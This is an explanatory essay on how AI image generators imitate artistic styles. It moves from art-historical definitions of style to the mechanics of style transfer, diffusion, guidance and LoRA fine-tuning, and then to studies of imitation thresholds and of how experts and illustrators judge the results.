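# Style imitation by AI image generators and the treatment of artistic style as a resource

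## What is an artistic style?

An image generator is a trained computer model that makes pictures from a text description, a reference image or both. The user's text, along with any attached images, is called the prompt. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of existing pictures, called the training data, much of which comes from the open web. *The Automation of Style* (Palmer and Sluis, 2024) describes how developers have scraped material ranging from Flickr photographs and design portfolios to eBay listings and medical scans. Anyone can then request a new picture "in the style of" a painter, an illustrator or a film studio, usually without the artist having been consulted.

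A style imitation is a new image that looks as if it came from a given artist, studio or tradition but does not copy any one work. People imitated styles by hand for centuries before computers could, but many artists object to automated imitation, saying that it uses their labour without payment and takes something that is personally theirs. The strength of these objections depends partly on what a style is, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the word.

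### Four uses of one word

In prompts and in scholarship, "style" can name any of these:

- one artist's manner, such as Van Gogh's;
- a school or movement, such as Impressionism;
- a medium, such as watercolour;
- a cultural tradition, such as the painting of Ming dynasty China.

Art teachers have long distinguished between several kinds of style. The textbook by LeMieux, Tekippe and Sachant teaches students to distinguish the style of a culture, of a movement or period, and of an individual. These categories overlap. For example, another college textbook, *Styles of Art*, classifies Ming dynasty art as a period style, but defines a period style by the culture that prevailed at the time.

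Medium is traditionally distinct from style. Watercolour is what a painter paints with, and two watercolourists can have quite different styles. An image generator has no paint and no camera, so "watercolour" and "photograph" can only describe how an image looks. Palmer and Sluis trace how photography came to be treated as a look, and conclude that "style" has broadened into a synonym for how something looks. One of their examples is a website that offers Edward Weston, the American modernist photographer, as an "AI art style". Weston was one of the "straight" photographers, who valued sharp focus and honest seeing and did not usually think they had a style.

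Computer scientists have used the word even more broadly. In 2014, researchers at Adobe and the University of California tried to make software recognise the style of a photograph, and took their style categories largely from groups on Flickr. These included camera modes (macro), genres (horror) and kinds of scene (hazy, sunny). In *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025) complain that researchers working on machine imitation of style rarely define the term and instead assume that we know a style when we see it.

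The looseness of the word matters because a claim about style can hold for one sense and fail for another. An illustrator whose name appears in a prompt might have a plausible grievance, and so might a community whose tradition is named, but nobody has one when a stranger makes a picture that looks like a watercolour. For the cases involving a named artist or tradition, a usable definition of a style is the recurring features, and the way of making choices behind them, that mark work as by one artist, group, period or tradition. The part about features comes from art history, and the emphasis on choices is closer to how working artists talk.

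### Style as constant form

The classic definition is by Meyer Schapiro, an American art historian, who wrote in 1953 that style usually means "the constant form" in the work of one artist or a group of artists. Schapiro added that the word sometimes also covers other things that stay constant, such as a work's elements, its qualities and what it expresses. On this view, one finds a style by comparing many works and noting what stays the same while the subjects change. For an archaeologist, Schapiro observed, style is a motif or pattern that helps to date a find and trace its origin. In the nineteenth century, Giovanni Morelli attributed paintings by the way a painter drew ears and hands, small details done more or less by habit.

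Heinrich Wölfflin, a Swiss art historian, studied the styles of whole periods. In *Principles of Art History* (1915), he compared the Renaissance art of the sixteenth century with the Baroque art of the seventeenth and described the change in five pairs of opposed terms. The best known pair is linear and painterly. A linear painter gives things firm outlines and surfaces, as if the viewer could touch them, while a painterly one gives up the outline and paints things as they appear to the eye, in patches of light and shade. Another pair, closed and open form, concerns composition. A closed composition is balanced within its frame and looks complete. In an open one, the figures may run diagonally or off the edge, and the scene seems to continue outside the frame. The remaining pairs are plane and recession, multiplicity and unity, and clearness and unclearness.

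Wölfflin was more modest about these terms than his reputation suggests. According to Mermet's *The Inner Form of Style* (2024), he accepted that other categories were possible and thought these ones would have to be adapted repeatedly for Japanese or old Nordic art. He saw them as a schema and considered the art itself "far richer and livelier".

Still, a viewer can check all five pairs against a finished picture without knowing who painted it or why, and the picture's subject matters little. This is why Porquet and colleagues see Wölfflin as the cultural precedent for what computer scientists call content–style separation, the assumption that one can split what a picture shows from how it shows it. The link is partly direct, since the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal drew on Wölfflin's theories in 2018 work on classifying paintings by machine.

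Mermet would disagree with this reading. On Mermet's account, Wölfflin did not see form as something added to a neutral subject, because he thought people in different periods saw different things, not just the same things in different ways. Mermet is probably right about what Wölfflin believed. But people can use Wölfflin's method without sharing that belief, and it is easy to apply a list of formal oppositions to pictures while ignoring what they depict.

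Art historians turned away from the idea of style. Jaś Elsner, who wrote the best-known short account of this decline, said that style was "the indisputable king of the discipline" for nearly all of the twentieth century, and dated the end of its dominance to the intellectual revolutions of the 1970s and 1980s. Scholars had come to care more about the circumstances of particular works, which sorting by form tends to leave out. According to Mermet, many now distrust formal methods. Palmer and Sluis also cite the influence of postmodernism, which made style seem conservative, superficial, and too focused on individuals and neat lines of influence from one to the next.

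The reference book *Critical Terms for Art History* gives a rough measure of how far style had fallen out of favour as a concept among art historians. Its first edition, in 1996, had no entry on style, as Bakoš recounts in *The End of Style?*. The second edition, in 2003, added one by Elsner, which ended with a warning about style: "If we abandon it entirely, we do so at our peril." Dealers and connoisseurs had never abandoned it, because they need it to authenticate works and because a recognisable style supports a price. People who now type artists' names into image generators are using, mostly without knowing it, a concept that specialists had partly abandoned.

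### Style as a way of choosing

Magazines, advertisers and brands hire illustrators for their style. Porquet and colleagues write that for these artists, style is a "generative principle" that the artist works out while drawing and that then guides the next decision. Illustrators use style to make new pictures, whereas historians mostly use the concept to sort existing ones.

Marloes de Vries, a picture-book illustrator, describes an illustration style as a combination of one's natural way of drawing, one's technique and the subjects one is interested in. This definition includes subject matter, which Wölfflin's categories set aside. Subject and technique also combine in Richard Avedon's photographic portraits, which are easy to recognise by their white backgrounds and even lighting. As Palmer and Sluis note, the white background is both what is in the picture and how Avedon made it, so there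 is no obvious way to separate the two.

The phrase "generative principle" comes from the anthropologist Eitan Wilf. *From Media Technologies That Reproduce Seconds to Media Technologies That Reproduce Thirds* (Wilf, 2013) describes a teacher, Henry, whom Wilf met during fieldwork on jazz. As a young player, Henry had learned a recorded blues solo by the trumpeter Kenny Dorham note for note. He played all five choruses at a jam session with better musicians, who thought he was improvising and were hugely impressed. When they asked what he wanted to play next, he pretended to be ill and went home, because he knew no other blues solo.

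Wilf compares this with a scene from the 1986 film *'Round Midnight*, in which an ageing saxophonist remembers a young player telling him in Brooklyn, "I play you better than you". The young man meant that he could improvise new solos as the older man would have done, not that he could repeat the old recordings. In terms Wilf borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, Henry had reproduced a "Second", a particular finished thing, while the young player had acquired a "Third", the disposition that produces such things. The philosopher Richard Wollheim made a related distinction in 1979 between general labels such as "Baroque", which reflect historians' interests, and an individual's style, which is a psychological reality in the artist.

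What a style imitation can achieve depends on which view of style one takes. If a style is a set of constant features, the finished pictures contain all of it, and a person or machine with enough of them has everything needed to reproduce it. If it is a way of choosing, the pictures show only the results of those choices. Suppose an illustrator has published thirty pictures, all with a flat orange sky. An imitator can copy the sky at once, but if none of the pictures shows a funeral, they do not settle whether the illustrator would use an orange sky for one. Many different rules fit the same thirty pictures but could give different results for the next one. The illustrator's preferences may also have changed.

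It may still be possible to recover a way of choosing. In *Defining Pictorial Style*, Willats and Durand suggest treating the description of a style as a hypothesis about the implicit rules that generated the pictures, which makes the description testable. Jazz students sometimes recover a master's way of playing mainly from recordings.

Software has had some success too. Wilf spent a summer in a laboratory whose researchers were building a marimba-playing robot that could improvise in the style of past jazz masters. Their program broke each master's recorded solos into chains of pitches and rhythms and calculated how likely each continuation was. In performance, it took the last few notes played, say two or three, and looked for the same sequence in the master's solos. It then randomly chose one of the notes that had followed that sequence, favoring those that had followed it more often,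 and repeated the process for the next note. The French researcher François Pachet's Continuator works on similar principles, picking up a pianist's style live and responding in that style. One pianist said that it played ideas that would have taken years to develop, and yet "everything it plays is unquestionably me".

This testimony is striking, but it comes from Pachet's own report on his own system. Statistics about which notes tend to follow which don't include the pianist's reasons for choosing them, so people may be recognising themselves in fairly shallow patterns. The four illustrators whom Porquet and colleagues interviewed reacted differently to imitations of their own work. They recognised pieces of their style but found the whole missing. We therefore need evidence to tell whether an imitator, human or machine, can use the features of an artist's work to learn how the artist chooses,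 and the answer may differ between artists and between arts.

### Imitation before AI

Copying a work and imitating a style have different tests of success. A viewer can check a copy of *The Starry Night* for mistakes by comparing it with the original. If someone paints a motorway in Van Gogh's manner, there is no original to match, so the only test is whether the picture could pass as one of his, and two people who know his work equally well might disagree.

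Artists imitate styles for many reasons. Before modernism, European artists trained by imitation, and painters' workshops expected apprentices to learn the master's methods. In a homage, an artist openly borrows another's manner out of admiration and hopes that viewers will notice. Pastiche is also open imitation, but it need not be admiring, and its maker may want a joke or a period flavour. A forger may have the same skills but uses them to deceive. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, for example, sold new compositions as lost Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s. A forgery differs from a homage mainly in what the maker tells the buyer, rather than in how the painting looks. The art trade has terms for honest imitations. When the auction house Christie's catalogues a painting as "Manner of Rembrandt", it means a work in Rembrandt's style but of a later date.

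A saxophonist told Wilf that if you copy Van Gogh or Monet, you get a Van Gogh or a Monet "on a bad day", because the feeling behind the work is not yours. Wilf disagrees, arguing that a diligent follower who has absorbed the principle behind the pictures can produce Monet on a great day, and that successful forgeries prove it. Forgeries at least prove that buyers and experts can be fooled, which is a weaker claim but may matter more to someone who sells pictures.

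The closest precedent for what image generators do comes from design studios. According to Porquet and colleagues, long before the technology existed, studios routinely saved money by having their own employees draw in the style of a freelance illustrator, at a fraction of what the freelancer would have charged. This was limited by the need to employ someone who could draw well enough. Critics of image generators use three terms for such practices. Commodification means turning something into a standard good that people can price, exchange and separate from its maker. Extraction means taking value from people's work or culture as if it were a raw material, usually without consent or payment. Appropriation is a broader term for taking or using what belongs, in some sense, to another person or group, and whether it is wrong in a given case takes further argument.

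## How does an image generator learn to reproduce a style?

A studio that imitated a freelancer's style by hand still needed someone who could draw. Software removed that need in stages. The best-known early method, from 2015, could repaint a photograph in the style of a single painting. Later generators associate an artist's name with a style, and users can now add a style the generator lacked by using a few dozen of an artist's pictures.

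### Style as correlations between features

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, started from a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. Such a network processes a picture in layers, each containing many filters. Each filter responds strongly wherever a particular feature occurs. In an early layer, the feature might be an edge at a certain angle, while features in later layers are larger and more complex. A filter's responses across the whole picture make up a channel.

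Gatys and colleagues took two measurements from this network. For content, they recorded the responses of a high layer position by position, which preserves the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. For style, they threw the positions away and recorded how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes each entry as how often two features appear together.

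Suppose a layer has two channels and the picture has four positions. Channel 1 responds to yellow and channel 2 to curved strokes.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (F₁) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Channel 2 (F₂) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| F₁ × F₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | G₁₁ = 6 |
| F₁ × F₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | G₁₂ = 4 |
| F₂ × F₂ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | G₂₂ = 5 |

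All of G₁₂ comes from the yellow curve at position 3. If both channels are reordered together, so that F₁ = (2, 1, 0, 1) and F₂ = (2, 0, 1, 0), the yellow curve moves to position 1 but the sums are still 6, 4 and 5. If channel 1 instead keeps its original order and only channel 2 changes, to (2, 1, 0, 0), G₁₂ drops to 2 because the strongest yellow and the strongest curve are no longer at the same position. The measure therefore records which colours and textures occur together, but not where they occur.

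This loss of position is only partial, because one response in a high layer covers a sizeable patch of the picture, and a swirl that fits inside the patch is preserved. The layout of the picture as a whole is lost. Gatys and colleagues found that they could reproduce larger structures as they included higher layers. The method also compares channels only within the same layer, as *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018) explains.

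To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels little by little. It tries to reduce a single number:

total error = α × content error + β × style error

The content error compares the new image with a photograph, and the style error compares it with a painting. For one layer with N channels and M positions, the style error is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices, divided by 4N²M². Suppose the painting has the matrix in the table, and the new image has the one in which only channel 2 moved. The two matrices differ by 2 in both G₁₂ and its mirror entry G₂₁, so the style error is (4 + 4) / 256, or about 0.03. The program then changes the pixels to lower the total error.

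Gatys and colleagues used this method to render a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the style of *The Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and several other works. When they weighted style heavily, they got a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, while weighting content heavily kept the town clear but weakened the resemblance to the painting. They conceded that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since usually no image matches both sources perfectly.

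This account of style is narrower than even Wölfflin's. A Gram matrix can capture the kind of contrast he drew between linear and painterly, but it mostly discards composition, which is what his contrast between closed and open form is about. The method also takes its style from one painting, so it cannot identify Schapiro's constant form, which is what stays the same across many works. For example, the Gram matrix of *The Starry Night* does not separate Van Gogh's habits from the look of that particular sky.

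### Learning by removing noise

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce high-quality images. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Take a picture x₀ from the training data.
2. Choose a noise level t at random, from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise).
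3. Mix the picture with random noise ε: xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones.
4. Have the network predict the noise from the mixture, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖².

For a single pixel, let a = 0.64, the true value 0.5 and the noise −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, its squared error is 0.01. That prediction implies a clean pixel value of (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise and predicting the clean picture are mathematically equivalent in general, so a network that gets better at one gets better at the other.

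To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Later work needs far fewer. For example, *The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025), a study of how a generator interprets artistic prompts, used 30.

### How a name acquires a look

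Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of generators that appears in most of the research on style imitation, adds text prompts, which the 2020 models lacked. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) describes how it works. An encoder compresses the picture, and the model adds and removes noise in the compressed version to save computing time. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers, which enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers that let the caption's words influence different parts of the picture. The training error is the same as before, except that the network now predicts the noise from both the noisy picture and the caption.

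Training a model to remove noise from captioned pictures is enough to tie an artist's name to a style. Suppose the picture is a Monet under heavy noise and the caption includes his name. Many clean pictures could lie under that noise, but far fewer of them are plausible Monets. The model therefore makes smaller errors when it uses the name, and training on many such pictures adjusts its weights to do so. Because nobody labels which features are stylistic, the model associates the name with anything that tends to accompany it.

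The names in these captions include those of artists whose work is still in copyright. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) used images by 100 artists, taken from LAION, the public collection of captioned web images on which developers trained Stable Diffusion. The work of 45 of these artists was outside the public domain. The researchers chose the 100 artists, so the share in LAION as a whole may differ.

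Some evidence suggests that the network handles artists' names differently from the names of things. Tang and colleagues combined five everyday objects with 30 artists in prompts such as "a dog in the style of Monet" and measured activity in the 16 cross-attention layers of one Stable Diffusion version. The middle layers responded more strongly to the artists than to the objects. This suggests that the network partly separates style from content, although no one designed it to. But strong activity in a layer does not prove that the style is stored there, and anyone hoping to remove a style from a model would need better evidence.

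### Guidance

Developers strengthen the pull of the prompt with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program drops the caption at random some of the time, so one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without. During generation, it makes both predictions and combines them. *DiffuVST* (2023), which applies the technique to writing stories about series of pictures, gives the formula as

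ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

where, for an image generator, z is the noisy picture, c is the prompt and w sets the strength. If the network predicts 0.5 at some point with the prompt and 0.2 without it, then w = 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The result lies well beyond either prediction, in the direction in which the prompt was already pushing. Users who compare settings should know that there are two conventions. In the formula above, w = 0 means following the prompt without extra emphasis. In the one that *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses, the ordinary setting is 1, and 0 means ignoring the prompt.

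Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance makes the images less varied. Guidance acts on the whole prompt, so for "a motorway in the style of Van Gogh" it exaggerates whatever distinguishes motorways and Van Goghs from pictures in general. Strong guidance would probably favour an artist's most distinctive features over subtler ones, as a caricature does, though this is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

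### Why layout and motifs come too

Unlike the 2015 method, diffusion training depends on where things are in the image. It measures the error in the network's prediction at every position, so a network that put the right brushstrokes in the wrong places would have a large error.

The heavier noise levels matter most for composition. When noise has wiped out the fine detail, the network can predict only the broad arrangement, such as where the horizon lies or whether a figure fills the frame. Ho and colleagues observed that large features also appear first during generation, and details last. They chose an error measure that gives less weight to nearly clean pictures, so training focuses on the harder cases. Their network also included self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another, so it can learn that something on the left usually goes with something on the right.

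The model also learns from many works captioned with the same artist's name. If most of the pictures with "Monet" in the caption show water and gardens, predicting water and gardens reduces the error just as predicting his brushwork does, so nothing in training leads the model to separate the two. This is a defect to a critic who wants to separate content from style, but Marloes de Vries counts an illustrator's subjects as part of the style, and by her definition the model is learning a part of style that the 2015 method missed.

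A diffusion model can learn some patterns of choice as well as constant features. If the illustrator with the orange skies paints them orange outdoors but always makes windows seen from indoors blue, the model could pick up that rule from enough captioned pictures, since following it lowers the error. But the training rewards only rules that show up in the pictures. If a user asks for the funeral that the illustrator never drew, the model will still generate one by combining what it has learned about funerals with what it has learned about the illustrator.

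### Fine-tuning on one artist

Many working illustrators have too few pictures in the training data for their names to have much effect. Fine-tuning gets around this by training an existing model further on a small set of images. The popular way to do this with less computation is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Much of a neural network consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

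W + BA

If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so together they hold 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a full 768 by 768 table of changes, but each row is a mixture of the same eight patterns. This restriction does little harm if the change needed is simple. A model that can already draw dogs, streets and faces does not have to relearn them to draw them in flat colours with a grainy edge. Because A and B are separate from W, a user can save them as a small add-on file and share them without the model.

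The illustrators' study by Porquet and colleagues shows how little is needed to reproduce a style. For each of four illustrators, they took 30 images from an online portfolio, with permission, and had software write the captions. They then trained a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 3,000 steps, using a rented online graphics processor.

LoRA is one of several related methods. DreamBooth adjusts the whole model and ties the new pictures to a made-up word such as "sks", so that a user can ask for a dog "in sks style". Custom Diffusion changes only the cross-attention layers, and StyleDrop adjusts less than 1% of the model. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new "word", a set of numbers in the text encoder's format, that produces the desired look. According to Tang and colleagues, someone used DreamBooth on a small set of works by the American illustrator Hollie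 Mengert and shared the resulting imitations publicly without attribution.

### Imitation from a reference image

Users can also attach a picture. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) distinguishes text-to-image from image-to-image generators, and many products do both. The picture can serve either of two purposes.

An image generator can restyle a user's photograph by adding a moderate amount of noise to it and then removing the noise under a prompt that names a style. An experiment by Ho and colleagues shows why the amount matters. They took a picture at a given noise level and removed the noise several times. The results shared only large-scale features when the noise was heavy, but everything except fine detail when it was light. A restyled family photograph therefore keeps the pose and grouping if the program adds a moderate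 amount of noise, and loses them if it adds too much.

Alternatively, the picture may serve as an example of the style. The software then converts it to numbers and feeds them to the network along with the text. The model's weights stay the same, so an imitation takes seconds and needs no training. Tang and colleagues illustrate the drawback with images of a dog under a tree in Monet's style. An unaltered model given one Monet painting as a reference produced less faithful and less consistent imitations than a model fine-tuned on his works. This is only one example, from a paper about the dangers of fine-tuning, but the result is plausible because a single reference has the same weakness as the single source painting used in the 2015 method.

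Several reference works can, at least in principle, help a generator reproduce a style. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, includes a task in which the generator receives a set of works by one artist and must produce a new work that the same artist could plausibly have made. The instructions list composition, subject matter, technique and colour among the things to study, so the task is much closer to learning how an artist makes choices than to matching a texture.

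### Generators inside chatbots

Since 2025 many people have made style imitations by asking a chatbot, but little is public about how these systems work. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* noted in February 2025 that many commercial models had undisclosed designs and training methods. Adobe, for instance, had said that its Firefly Image 3 was based on diffusion but had only partly disclosed how it worked. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it described the system as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. A diffusion model instead refines the whole picture at once.

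The difference in design probably matters little to what such a model learns, because a system that predicts each piece of a picture from the caption and the pieces before it also has to get the layout and motifs right. The secrecy about training data matters more, because outsiders cannot count how many of an artist's pictures went into a closed model. The best study of that question therefore uses older, open models.

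### How many pictures does a model need?

In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), Verma, Rassin and colleagues wanted to find how many training images a model needs before it starts to imitate an artist. Testing this directly would mean training many models from scratch, each with a different number of pictures by the same artist. They estimated this would cost around $10 million, so they compared different artists within existing models instead.

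One study examined 400 classical and 400 modern artists, who had anywhere from zero to tens of thousands of images in the training data. It counted each artist's pictures by searching the captions for the artist's name, then using a classifier to discard images that did not show the artist's work. Captions alone are unreliable, since only about 60% of the images whose captions named someone showed that person or their style. That figure is for the whole study, which also covered the faces of celebrities and politicians.

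Next they generated 1,000 images per artist, using five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". They scored each image's similarity to the artist's real pictures with CSD, a model that *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) describes as trained on images labelled with style tags. Finally, they ordered the artists from fewest training images to most and used a standard statistical procedure to find the first point at which the average score jumped, which they call the imitation threshold.

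| Model | Training data | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B (English) | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B (English) | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 330 | 292 |

A few hundred pictures were enough for a model to imitate a style, even in training collections of between 400 million and nearly 6 billion. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, Monet had 95,682 pictures by the paper's count, far above the threshold for imitation, while the Norwegian painter Harriet Backer had 166 and was below it. An art expert rated images for 20 of the styles, half from each side of the threshold. The ratings correlated closely with the automatic scores (0.91), and the expert's judgement of whether an imitation succeeded matched the threshold 95% of the time. These results are encouraging,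 but they rely on one person's judgement.

The general scale is more reliable than the exact figures. When Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets of the artists, the threshold of 304 varied by about 56 in either direction. The threshold also depends on how they measured similarity. The first version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), compared generated images with all of an artist's training pictures and put the threshold at 112, while the later version used only the ten most similar pictures.

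Verma and colleagues also assume that artists are interchangeable, so that a painter with 300 pictures shows what would happen to any other painter with 300. They checked that artists with nearly equal counts had nearly equal scores on average, which supports the assumption for averages but is little evidence about an individual. They state that their method cannot give a threshold for Van Gogh specifically. A painter with an unmistakable style might need fewer pictures than one who worked in several styles. Counting pictures by artist name also causes errors. In the first version, the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have 19 images but scored highly, apparently because 15,850 more had captions with just "Mossa".

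As a further check, they fine-tuned a model on subjects it had never encountered. It needed about 250 images of each, which they compared with an estimate of 234 for the same model. The 234 is the first version's figure for politicians' faces and doesn't match any art-style threshold in either version, so the check probably concerned faces.

Verma and colleagues suggest that if an artist falls below the threshold, a model trained on that data cannot reproduce the style, and that this could help to settle copyright claims. But their finding covers only what a model can do from its original training when someone types an artist's name. The first version of their paper excluded methods like DreamBooth, which aim to imitate from very few examples, and the four illustrators in Porquet's study recognised pieces of their styles in the output of models fine-tuned on 30 images each. Harriet Backer's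 low count therefore does not prevent someone who has images of her paintings from fine-tuning a model to imitate her style.

### Learning a style and memorising a picture

A model has memorised a training image when it reproduces that particular image. If a user asks for a starry night by Van Gogh and gets *The Starry Night*, the model may have stored the painting. A model that can produce a convincing motorway in Van Gogh's style has learned something more general.

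An image generator learns styles and memorises individual pictures through the same training. Reproducing a picture exactly is the best way to reduce the error on that picture, but a model with billions of training images cannot store them all in detail, so it reduces the total error more by learning what they have in common. Verma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, and a famous painting may occur on thousands of web pages. Ho and colleagues tested whether their 2020 model was overfitting, or fitting its training pictures at the expense of new ones, by comparing its performance on the two. The gap was tiny, which indicated that the model was not overfitting.

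Fine-tuning raises the risk again. With 30 pictures and 3,000 steps, the model trains on each picture about 100 times if every step uses one picture. To help the model keep its earlier abilities, DreamBooth mixes in ordinary images that the original model generated.

Measures of style similarity can confuse learning a style with copying pictures. The score that Verma and colleagues use is high when a generated image resembles an artist's closest training pictures, so a near-copy would score very well. They worded their prompts differently from the training captions to make direct copying less likely. But "A painting in the style of X" names no subject, so the model can still reproduce the artist's best-known compositions. A prompt for something the artist never painted is a better test of style learning, because the training data contains no picture of it by that artist to copy.

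## How close do the imitations come, and what do they miss?

How close an imitation of a style seems depends largely on who is judging. Art historians have rated generated pictures, illustrators have examined copies of their own styles, and researchers have built software to score style. The two most detailed studies with human judges appeared in 2025 and used generators that have since been surpassed. Tests from 2026 suggest that some of the faults reported in those studies remain.

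### What art historians see

*How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* (Deliège, Marlot and colleagues, 2025) tested version 6 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The test covered abstract art, Cubism, Expressionism, Impressionism and Surrealism, along with a famous man and a less famous woman from each movement, such as Claude Monet and Mary Cassatt for Impressionism. Short prompts like "A painting in the style of Pablo Picasso" produced 20 images for each movement and each artist, or 300 in all.

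Three experts in art history and visual semiotics (the study of how images carry meaning) rated each set on nine scales from 0 to 100. Some of the scales come from Wölfflin's opposed terms:

- layout: centred or reaching the edges, left–right symmetry, top–bottom symmetry;
- form: sharp or blurred, parallel or intersecting lines, dense or sparse lines;
- colour and surface: strong or muted colours, even or concentrated light, painterly or photographic texture.

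None of the nine concerns what the pictures show.

The experts gave each rating as a range wide enough to cover about 95% of the pictures. They rated each generated set and also the real work of that movement or painter, which they judged from their own knowledge, looking things up if needed. That made 810 ratings, or 135 comparisons between real and generated work for each expert.

Deliège and colleagues then sorted the comparisons into four levels. A generated set counted as a stereotype if the middle of its range fell inside the real range but the range was less than two thirds as wide. It was a fair match if the middle fell inside the real range and the width was between two thirds and one and a half times the real one. An excellent match overlapped the real range almost completely, and anything else was bad. Suppose an expert places real Monets between 30 and 50 on the scale from sharp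 to blurred:

| Range for the generated images | Middle | Width compared with the real range | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 50 | 41 | 0.9 | Excellent |
| 40 to 58 | 49 | 0.9 | Fair |
| 36 to 44 | 40 | 0.4 | Stereotype |
| 45 to 53 | 49 | 0.4 | Stereotype |
| 60 to 80 | 70 | 1.0 | Bad |

A stereotype is supposed to match the average of an artist's work but lack its variety. In practice, a set rated 45 to 53 also counts as one, even though it is well away from the centre of Monet's work and partly outside his range.

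The three experts' ratings differed widely. The harshest rated 59% of the comparisons bad and 32% stereotyped. The most lenient rated 61% fair and 21% excellent, and the third rated 26% excellent, 35% fair and 33% stereotyped. For 58 of the 135 comparisons, they chose three different levels. They all chose the same level for only two, rating Midjourney's reproduction of the density of Hilma af Klint's lines excellent and its use of parallel and intersecting lines in Surrealism stereotyped.

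Two agreements out of 135 is about what chance would produce. Three people assigning the levels at random in the same proportions would agree on between one and five. The experts may still have ranked the pictures similarly, since a strict expert and a lenient one can put pictures in the same order and still seldom give them the same level. But the study can't establish what share of styles Midjourney gets right, because the answer depends heavily on which expert you ask.

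In all three experts' raw ratings, the differences between real and generated work followed a different pattern for the colour criteria than for the layout criteria. This contrast disappeared once the researchers sorted the ratings into levels, perhaps because the levels ignore direction. For example, a set that is too symmetrical and one that is not symmetrical enough can both be "fair". So the generator probably goes wrong in different ways on colour and on layout, but there is no sign that it does worse on one than the other. No expert found the famous men significantly better imitated than the women.

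The experts found the imitations convincing at first glance, but on a closer look they noticed that Midjourney exaggerated left–right symmetry and rendered blur as hazy effects with sharp outlines. Its brushstrokes were often more pronounced than those in the originals but had no raised texture. When imitating a particular artist, it relied on that artist's best-known works.

The experts always knew which pictures were generated, and this may have made them stricter. The researchers had tried to hide this but gave up because even non-experts could easily tell. That counts against the imitations, although some of the real paintings were too famous to be mistaken for generated ones.

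### What the artists see

Artists can judge things that no set of formal scales covers. Porquet and colleagues had four illustrators each spend two to three hours with a model fine-tuned on 30 of their own pictures. The illustrators wrote whatever prompts they liked, and all four models also received the prompt "the last supper". Each illustrator then looked at the other three models' output.

The artists all recognised pieces of their work in the imitations. One said colour was what the model "does best". Another was surprised by the texture of some clouds, which he called a prominent feature of his work, and several liked the shading. None thought these pieces amounted to their style, mostly because of how the model had used them. One artist pointed to an area of texture and asked whether it was grass or rocks, because she draws the two differently and the model had mixed them. Another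 recognised a neon green from his own palette but would not have combined it with the other colours in the image.

Subject matter caused more trouble. One illustrator, who does not draw animals, found her model's attempt at a zoo unrepresentative of her style, though she joked that she would be bad at it too. Another recalled a school exhibition of self-portraits for which everyone else drew a face. She drew herself holding herself in her hands, because she didn't know how to convey her style in just a face. She recognized herself more readily in the results of her own prompts, which were full of birds and oversized flowers, than in those of the researchers' generic prompts. For these illustrators, style includes what to draw as well as how to draw it, and the two could not be separated.

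The illustrators were easier to convince when the style was someone else's. One felt that the imitations of her work lacked the pleasure she takes in varying the thickness of a single line. A colleague who saw the same images was amazed that the model had captured exactly this about her brushwork, but added that she did not know the illustrator's work very well. Porquet and colleagues explain the difference by familiarity, since people notice more of what is missing when they know a style better. Friends of an illustrator also tended to spot smaller errors, such as a buckled shoe that was wrong for his style.

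Other explanations are possible. Illustrators have an interest in believing that software cannot replace them, and each had spent hours with their own model, so they had probably seen more of its failures. The friends' reactions support familiarity as the explanation, but they are only anecdotes.

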